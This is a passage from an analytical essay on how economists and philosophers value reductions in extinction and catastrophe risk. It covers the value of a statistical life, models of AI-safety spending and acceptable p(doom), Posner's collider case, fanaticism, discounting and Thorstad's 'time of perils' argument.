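Their case for the pandemic measures is stronger, because it doesn't need a forecast of something that has never happened. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the yearly risk is about 1%. Cutting that risk to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

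Counting only Americans also understates the benefits, since the same measures protect people in other countries. A project that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious figures, but a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it spent.

Refuges are harder to justify in this way. A well-stocked bunker might let a few thousand survivors rebuild civilisation, but it would save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley suggest basing spending on refuges on how much citizens care about humanity's survival. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year.

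### Paying to make AI safer

The economist Charles Jones applies the value of life to AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He notes that at $10 million a life, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year's output per person in the United States, about $85,000. He also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of output in response to COVID-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

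His model describes people who care only about themselves and spend part of their income for ten years to reduce a single extinction risk at the end of that period. In the main case, the risk is 1% without any spending, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of output every year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

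The recommended share varies considerably with the assumptions. It falls to 8.3% if the original risk is 0.5% or if a life is worth $5 million, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including an original risk anywhere between zero and 2%. The average recommended share was 8.1% of output, but in a third of the runs it was best to spend nothing.

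These recommendations are hard to reconcile with valuing a life at $10 million. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point. That comes to about $40 million per expected life saved.

The trouble seems to lie in how the model treats time. Let *e* be the share of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate, *T* the number of years of spending, and *w* the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of income. Jones's rule, in its approximate form, is to spend something only if

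*e* × *T* × *w* > 1

In the main case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so spending looks well worthwhile. But people who spend for ten years also bear the cost for ten years. If the model counted all ten years of both costs and benefits, *T* would cancel out and leave 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, and the best amount to spend would be nothing.

AI safety could still be a good investment, but that depends heavily on how much the spending reduces the risk. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion, about 1.4% of one year's American output, would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's main case, the same share of output would cut it by only about 0.005 points. If the first few hundred billion dollars would reduce the risk as much as Shulman and Thornley assume, Jones's values support spending them. Jones's estimate of willingness to pay to remove a 1% risk is also sound as a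 rough upper limit on what people should spend to eliminate it.

### How much danger to accept for faster growth

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what chance of extinction would be acceptable in return for the wealth that AI might bring. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.) They imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity and must decide whether to build an AI that can do every economically valuable job better than people. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without the AI, and growth rises to 30% a year with it. But the AI would also take over the important decisions, and if it were misaligned, meaning that its goals conflicted with human flourishing, it would kill everyone at once.

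The answer turns on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growiec and Prettner measure the benefit of consuming *C*, where 1 is bare subsistence, as

(*C*^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

Death counts as zero. A higher θ means greater risk aversion. When θ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, so each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, and the total can grow without limit. When θ is above 1, the benefit approaches a ceiling, as in the earlier example (where θ = 2) of the person with $1 million who would refuse any sum to accept a 10% risk of death. People already near the ceiling would gain little benefit from enormous wealth, but would lose nearly the maximum benefit if they died.

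With θ at 1.5, which they consider realistic, and a discount rate of 3%, the planner should build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner should build it only if extinction were at least 196 years away. If the danger kept rising with consumption, the planner should never build it. With θ at 1, however, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of 45%.

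Much of this range comes from an assumption about subsistence. The published thresholds fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which would mean an average American could get by on little more than $1 a year. This makes present life look extremely good, and increasingly so as θ rises. The table shows the resulting value of a year of life in the model. For comparison, the US health department's figure of $611,000 is about 11 times average yearly consumption. The last column resets the subsistence level so that a year of life is worth that much in every row.

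| θ | Published limit on extinction risk | Implied value of a year of life | Limit if a year of life is worth 11 years' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 years' consumption | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 years' consumption | about 10% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 years' consumption | about 5% |

So the strictest limits come from valuing life far more highly than any safety agency does. Someone who thinks the official figures are much too low may welcome this, but should then want equally strict limits on cars and power stations. Holding the value of life at the official level still leaves a ninefold range, and it makes the planner much more willing to gamble. (Many people would consider a 5% chance of killing everyone outrageous. That may be a reason to doubt the whole method at this scale.)

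Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption the planner would give up to make the AI safe if nobody can stop its development. With θ at 1, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because, with growth of 30% a year, people who made it would be back at today's level of consumption in about seven years. Removing both a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction after 50 years is worth about 25% of consumption.

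They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and estimate current spending at close to zero percent of output. Their figures show that an effective remedy would be worth a great deal. But the planner in their model pays for guaranteed safety, which isn't available, and the model doesn't establish how much risk a real research budget would remove.

### Whether a tiny risk makes a life cheaper

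Economists had argued about the value of life in catastrophes well before these models of AI. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner discussed asteroid strikes, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. According to Parson's *The Big One* (2007), Posner thought that all four deserved more attention and that cost-benefit analysis could help assess them.

One of Posner's examples was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island, which smashed atomic nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would destroy the Earth. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, sets out Posner's calculation. Posner valued each life at $50,000, or $300 trillion for the six billion people then alive. He doubled this to include future people, and discounting reduced the total to $500 trillion. He assumed a one-in-ten-million chance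 of disaster each year for ten years, which made the expected loss $500 million.

Posner put the collider's scientific benefits at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion. After he subtracted the expected loss from a catastrophe, the collider was $100 million worse than no collider. If he had counted only people already alive, the expected loss would have been $250 million and the collider would have passed the cost-benefit test.

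Wage studies at the time suggested a value of about $5 million per life, a hundred times Posner's figure. He chose the lower figure because he thought the compensation people demand falls faster than the risk, and might reach zero for a tiny risk. Johnson replied that a life is worth no less when the risk of losing it is small, since "dead is dead". At $5 million each, six billion lives are worth $30 quadrillion, and the expected loss over ten years is $30 billion.

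Johnson is right about which figure to use. An annual risk of one in ten million for each of six billion people means 600 expected deaths a year. A regulator shouldn't treat those deaths as a hundred times less important just because each person's risk is tiny. Posner's method, like Mishan's, which Broome attacked, could treat them as costless.

The price of risk doesn't have to change as Posner supposed, either. In the earlier example of a person with $1 million, compensation per expected death levels off at about $9 million as the risk shrinks. Survey answers barely change with the size of the risk, which implies an even higher value of life for smaller risks. Posner himself used a higher figure in a talk reported by Reason magazine, where he valued the victims of a bioterrorist attack at $7 million each. With an allowance for pain and suffering, the deaths of 100 million Americans came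 to $1 quadrillion, more than his figure for the extinction of the human race.

Posner is right, though, that the price per unit of risk can depend on the size of the risk. Johnson attributes this to irrationality, but it isn't irrational for the person with $1 million to refuse any sum for a 10% risk of death. Johnson's $5 million is also a price for small risks, so it is reasonable to use it for still smaller ones, but not as the value of a life at every level of danger.

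Johnson also objects that the result changes too easily with its assumptions to be useful. By changing Posner's value of a life to $35,000 and raising the yearly research benefits from $250 million to $350 million, he turned the loss of $100 million into a gain of $1.1 billion. He concludes that cost-benefit analysis is little help in such cases. But at $5 million a life, the analysis gives a useful threshold for physicists to check the risk against. On Posner's other figures, and counting only people then alive, the collider was worth running if the chance of disaster was below about 1 in 750 million a year.

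### Deaths that come all at once

A disease that kills 1,000 people every year and a pandemic that has a 1% chance each year of killing 100,000 both cause 1,000 expected deaths a year. Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2017), in *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, argue that societies usually take more care to prevent deaths when they can predict the number fairly accurately. Both groups of victims are statistical lives, so this differs from the preference for saving a trapped miner over an unknown driver.

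The Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, gives two of their reasons: low probabilities are hard to estimate, and people can have rational incentives to treat a small risk as smaller than it is. The pandemic example shows how both could happen. There is a 61% chance that 50 years of records contain no such pandemic, in which case an analyst who relied on them would see no danger. A minister who serves for four years has a 96% chance of leaving office before one happens. During those four years, spending on ordinary hospitals will help patients recover, while spending on pandemic preparation will probably produce nothing that voters notice.

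The minister's incentive explains the neglect but doesn't justify it. The 1,000 expected deaths matter as much in either case, unless we have some reason to care less about people who would die together. If anything, a sudden disaster does extra damage by overwhelming hospitals and governments. Shulman and Thornley report that Congress passed only about $2 billion of new spending on pandemic prevention after COVID-19, even though the pandemic had made the danger familiar. They add that politicians gain little by campaigning against dangers that few voters know about.

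### From small private risks to the death of everyone

All these calculations depend on a figure that economists estimated by observing people accept small risks to themselves. Critics can reasonably doubt that it is relevant to the death of everyone.

A cost-benefit analysis can value a small reduction in extinction risk at $10 million per life even if Americans couldn't pay that rate to avoid certain extinction. One version of the objection is that they couldn't, since 340 million lives at $10 million each come to $3.4 quadrillion, more than a century of the country's output. But the analysis doesn't require anyone to be able to pay that total. A programme that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would give each person a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of death for $10, and people already pay for reductions like that.

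The risk reduction from Shulman and Thornley's package is also within the range usually studied. Economists often ask people about risks of around 1 in 10,000. In the cautious case, the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 1 in 18,000 a year for ten years, at a cost of about $120 per person a year.

The objection is much stronger against large risks. The person with $1 million would pay about $900 to eliminate a 1 in 10,000 risk. Multiplying both numbers by a thousand would give $900,000 for a 10% risk, but the same formula gives about $474,000, because each dollar matters more as the money runs out. For risks as large as some that people fear from AI, analysts have to model the loss of income directly. Jones tries to do this, as do Growiec and Prettner.

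A similar problem arises when several dangers compete for the same money. The American Economic Association describes research which found that a defence against asteroids would be worth less if climate change were no longer a threat, and which concluded that governments should assess projects together rather than separately. Different measures against the same danger can also overlap. In an illustration from Shulman and Thornley, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point. Assessing the measures separately and adding the results would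 therefore give a reduction of one percentage point, when the two together achieve three-quarters of a point.

The other version of the objection is that extinction is a different kind of loss. A worker who accepts $100 for a slightly more dangerous job expects that, if they die, their children will live on and other people will finish what they started. Extinction would prevent both. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may rightly accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity should accept of extinction, because a population can replace individuals who die but can't recover from extinction. This suggests that the VSL is too low for extinction even if future people have no claim of their own, because many people now alive care about what happens after they die.

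In one respect, however, the usual figures may overstate the loss if everyone died at once. They may partly reflect people's concern for the family they would leave behind, and Greaves counts grief and disrupted plans among the harms of a death, but nobody would be left to grieve. Johnson makes the same point about a planet that disappears into a black hole.

For most people, dying along with everyone they love is surely worse than dying and leaving them bereaved, so the VSL probably understates what the living have at stake in extinction. Wage studies can't show by how much, because employers don't offer extra pay for a risk to the whole human race.

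## Whether tiny chances of enormous losses should decide policy

Cutting the chance of human extinction by one in a billion would save about eight expected lives among the eight billion people now alive. At $10 million each, that is worth $80 million. The value is much larger if people who could live later also count. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, there could be 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) future lives. The same cut in risk would then save ten million expected lives, which by that measure is ten times as good as saving a million people for certain.

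A government that followed this reasoning would let a million people die for a programme that had a 99.9999999% chance of making no difference.

This calculation gives each life a finite value, but the number of possible lives has no obvious limit, and a large enough number can outweigh any sure benefit, much as an infinite value would. Bostrom also estimates that there could be 10⁵² lives of ordinary length if computers ran most future minds. Cutting the risk by one in 10⁴⁰ would then be worth a trillion lives.

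### The case for accepting the result

Bostrom assumes that people's lives are usually good, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when the person lives or whether they exist yet. Anyone who accepts these assumptions and judges policies by expected value has to accept the result of the calculation. Bostrom concludes that people who want to help humanity as a whole should generally try to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. This is only a rule of thumb, since he accepts that other moral aims matter too.

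The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the survivors' descendants could continue it for far longer.

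Someone can agree with Parfit and still refuse to give up a million lives for a one-in-a-billion chance of a much better outcome. Such a person rejects fanaticism, the view that any chance of a good outcome, however tiny, is better than a certain modest good if the outcome is good enough. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, also applies the idea to losses, so that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse than the certainty of that outcome.

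### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to avoid fanaticism, which they call recklessness. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1%. But after 50,000 swaps the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

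Under a reckless theory, it is right to take all the swaps. Under a timid theory, it is right to reject at least one, so at some point no reward, however large, justifies a tiny fall in probability. The remaining option is to say that every ticket is better than the one before, but that the last isn't better than the first. This is like accepting every step of Norcross's argument from death to headaches and rejecting the conclusion. Both have the drawback that every available choice may be worse than some other.

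Recklessness reintroduces the problem of infinite value, even for a planner who gives each life a finite value. For any certain finite benefit, a reckless planner prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some much larger finite benefit. An infinite benefit would be better still, so the planner must also prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of that. The same argument works for any probability above zero, so the planner must rank any chance of an infinite benefit above every finite one.

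Beckstead and Thomas imagine distant descendants who are almost certain that nobody can achieve anything of infinite value. These people can build a utopia or spend their resources looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If they are reckless, they will keep looking, because they will never be completely certain that the search is hopeless. In practice, helping humanity survive and flourish may be the best way to pursue both finite and infinite goods. But the reasons would still be strange, since the main point of preventing climate change, for example, would be to improve the odds of an infinite payoff.

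Recklessness can also make a gamble better than every one of its possible results. Suppose a gamble offers a half chance of 2 units of value, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8 and so on. Each possible prize is finite but adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Reckless players would therefore give back any prize they won in order to play again.

### A ceiling on value

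The simplest way to be timid is to put a ceiling on total value, as Lazar and Lee-Stronach did for headaches. If all future lives together can never count for more than a trillion lives today, a one-in-a-billion cut in extinction risk is worth at most 1,000 lives, so the government should save the million people.

But the value of helping people now would then depend on things nobody can affect. If enough people lived wonderful lives in a remote galaxy long ago, the total may already be near the ceiling, in which case lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost nothing. This seems implausible, as Beckstead and Thomas say.

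Even with a ceiling on total value, a very unlikely possibility can decide policy. In another of their examples, historians in a utopia have good evidence that life was always excellent, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the evidence is right, total value is near its ceiling and a benefit to everyone alive counts for very little. A policy that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true might then be better than one that helps everyone alive only if the evidence is right.

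Limiting the importance of disasters also requires a limit on how bad things can get. This is harder to believe, because another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of it. A government that accepted such a limit might choose to risk a disaster a trillion times as large in exchange for a very slightly lower chance of it happening.

### Ignoring the smallest chances

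A government could instead ignore very small probabilities, although such rules work poorly when small risks add up. The proposed thresholds also differ enormously. Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) reports that the Marquis de Condorcet suggested about 1 in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel 1 in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton 1 in 2,000 trillion. The first two thresholds would let a government ignore the one-in-a-billion cut and save the million people, but Monton's would not.

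Beckstead and Thomas suggest a version that ignores the most extreme outcomes at both ends of the range, except to break ties. This avoids some of the problems with how people describe outcomes, but it still gives very odd results near the threshold. For example, a gamble with a probability just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives would be no better than one with a probability just above it of creating a single good life.

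People may also be unsure whether fanaticism is true. If they treat this like any other uncertainty and maximise expected value across moral theories, even a small degree of belief in a fanatical theory will make their choices fanatical. They can avoid this by following the theory they find most likely, but then they have to ignore every other theory, even one they find almost as likely.

### People who may never exist

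Someone who gives no weight to people who may never exist can reject the calculation because it counts them. On that view, the one-in-a-billion cut in extinction risk is again worth eight lives, so saving a million people is clearly better.

On the strictest version of this view, only people already alive matter, so a government could bury waste that would poison a city in 500 years, as long as it harmed nobody before then. A more moderate version counts harm to anyone who will exist, but does not treat it as a loss if happy people are never born. This is more plausible, but its defenders need to explain why we should avoid creating people whose lives would be miserable. If failing to create a happy life is no loss, it is hard to see why a life's misery should count against creating it.

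The view also makes the difference between Parfit's two wars quite small, since the second kills only 80 million more people than the first. But some reasons to prevent extinction don't depend on counting possible lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe some loyalty to the shared project of humanity's future, including its science, its art and the hopes of parents for their grandchildren. That loyalty could justify spending a lot to remove a 1% risk of extinction. But since it doesn't involve multiplying anything by 10¹⁶, it gives little reason to prefer a one-in-a-billion cut in extinction risk to saving a million people.

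### Discounting future deaths

Economists usually give future costs and benefits less weight the further away they are. In *The Cost of a Human Life, Statistically Speaking* (The Globalist, 2012), adapted from a book, Frank Partnoy asks how much we should pay now to prevent ten billion deaths in 500 years. At $8 million per life, the total loss would be $80 quadrillion. Its value today is that sum divided by (1 + the annual discount rate)⁵⁰⁰.

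| Yearly discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|
| 7% | $163 |
| 3% | $31 billion |
| 1% | $553 trillion |
| 0.1% | $49 quadrillion |
| 0% | $80 quadrillion |

At 7%, one death today counts for as much as about 490 trillion deaths in 500 years.

Part of a discount rate may be pure time preference, which gives benefits less weight simply because they come later. Many philosophers reject this because they see no reason why a death should matter less if it happens later. Someone poisoned by buried waste in 500 years loses as much as someone poisoned by it tomorrow.

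Economic growth is a better reason to discount money. If people are richer in future, an extra dollar will do them less good, but they will also pay more for safety. Broome's weights give a healthy year the same value whatever a person's income. If analysts used them across time as well as between countries, growth would be a reason to discount lost crops and houses, but not deaths. The $163 figure comes from discounting money at 7% while keeping the value of a life at $8 million for five centuries.

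An economist might point out that $163 invested at 7% would grow to $80 quadrillion in 500 years. But nobody can promise that return for so long, and the money might not be able to save anyone by then.

Uncertainty does justify some discounting, because humanity might die out before the benefit arrives. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which gives humanity a 61% chance of lasting another 500 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. Someone unsure which economist is right should use a rate close to Ng's. At 0.1% a year, humanity lasts 1,000 more years on average, and at 0.01% it lasts 10,000. If the two rates are equally likely, the average is 5,500 years, which is what a constant risk of about 0.018% a year would give.

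So if uncertainty is the only reason for discounting, preventing the ten billion deaths is worth at least $49 quadrillion today. That is far more than the world could pay, but few policies would be certain to prevent such a disaster. Cutting its probability by one in a billion would be worth at least $49 million, an ordinary sum for a government.

Discounting for uncertainty has a much larger effect on Bostrom's sum, because the sum covers a billion years. If the risk of extinction is a constant 0.1% a year, the expected number of future lives for a population of one billion falls from 10¹⁶ to about 10¹⁰. A one-in-a-billion cut in extinction risk is then worth ten lives instead of ten million.

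### When high risk makes survival worth less

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high risk of extinction often makes prevention less valuable, because if we survive one danger, another will probably kill us soon afterwards. People who think extinction is likely usually take this as a reason to spend more on preventing it.

In the simplest model, each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v* ÷ *r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*. The benefit is therefore

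(*f* × *r*) × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 0.2%. But cutting the risk by a fixed amount, such as 0.1 percentage points, is worth a hundredth as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 0.2%.

Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one raises the value of reducing the risk only a little. If a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, cutting a 20% risk to 18% is worth half as much as the present century. If it grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century.

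The result changes if we are living in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", a short period of high risk before a long period of safety. The table shows, in centuries of human life, the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
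|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for them to spend a lot on surviving if the danger lasts only a weekend. But if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

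Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. Sagan hoped humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but it would do much less against an engineered disease or a hostile AI that could follow them there.

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replies that the time of perils doesn't have to be likely to matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then practically disappears for the rest of Earth's billion habitable years. If that is true, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth about 160,000 centuries of human life. Multiplying that by the 1% chance still leaves 1,600 centuries, and the other 99% of the probability hardly affects the total.

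Thorstad replies that 1% may be far too high. The claim requires that risk is high now, falls quickly to a very low level and stays there for perhaps a billion years. If the probability of this is 1 in 100,000, the cut is worth only 1.6 centuries in Chappell's case, and at 1 in 10¹⁵ it is worth almost nothing. Thorstad points out that anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes, such as a future where everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever.

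Chappell is more convincing about carols. People want to avoid extinction and will try to make it less likely, so a safer future is much more plausible than a musical one. But that only supports expecting some fall in risk, whereas the figure of 1,600 centuries depends on near-perfect safety for a billion years.

A commenter on Chappell's post, Toby Crisford, pointed out that the risk could also fall slowly. Suppose it is one in six this century, one in seven in the next, one in eight in the one after, and so on. The risk doesn't have to become implausibly low any time soon, yet the expected length of humanity's future is infinite. But it is infinite only because of extremely long futures. The first billion years add only about 72 centuries to the expected length, so anyone who uses this argument to claim that the stakes are astronomical has to assume that humanity will outlast life on Earth.

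Other replies don't depend on the time of perils. In the discussion after Mathers's *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (2025), Trammell cites Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's argument that a donation to asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much good in the long run as one to the best ordinary charity does in the short run, even on fairly low estimates of the future's value. Thorstad accepts that an early asteroid survey was a good investment but considers it a special case. Another commenter objects that asteroid monitoring may already have enough money.

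### Which risks are tiny

Bostrom reports that estimates of a 10% to 20% chance of existential catastrophe this century are fairly typical among people who have studied the question, though these estimates rely heavily on judgement. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The table compares Ord's published estimates with two much smaller probabilities.

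| Event | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (Ord) | 1 in 6 |
| Existential catastrophe from climate change within a century (Ord) | 1 in 1,000 |
| Existential catastrophe from natural causes within a century (Ord) | 1 in 10,000 |
| $1 billion of well-chosen spending prevents an AI catastrophe (Greaves and MacAskill) | At least 1 in 100,000 |
| Collider disaster in a given year (Posner) | 1 in 10 million |

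Ord's figures are not tiny by the standards of ordinary safety policy. Even his estimate of the natural risk comes to about one micromort per person per year. That estimate has the strongest evidence, because humanity has survived natural dangers for hundreds of thousands of years. We have no such record with engineered diseases or advanced AI, so his estimates of those risks could be much too high or much too low.

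The chance that a particular project prevents a catastrophe is usually far smaller than the chance of the catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for $1 billion of spending, a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, is close to Condorcet's threshold. If the benefit is proportional to the spending, a $1,000 donation has only a 1 in 100 billion chance, which Condorcet and Borel would both ignore. But a million such donations add up to $1 billion, so it makes more sense to judge them together.

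At $10 million per life, a $1 billion project must save 100 lives in expectation to be worth funding. If we count only people now alive, it does so by cutting extinction risk by 1 in 80 million. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate is 800 times that, so if it is even roughly right, the benefit to people now alive is enough to justify the spending. If we count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, a cut of 1 in 100 trillion is enough. For projects that would protect people now alive, counting possible future lives therefore changes the decision only when the cut in risk is between 1 in 100 trillion and 1 in 80 million.

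Nobody can estimate probabilities reliably in most of that range. Bostrom cites work by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg on why very low estimates are hard to trust. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the world. If one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the chance of disaster in those cases is one in a million, possible mistakes add a risk of one in a billion. That is a thousand times the calculated risk, so refining the original figure would hardly change the total.
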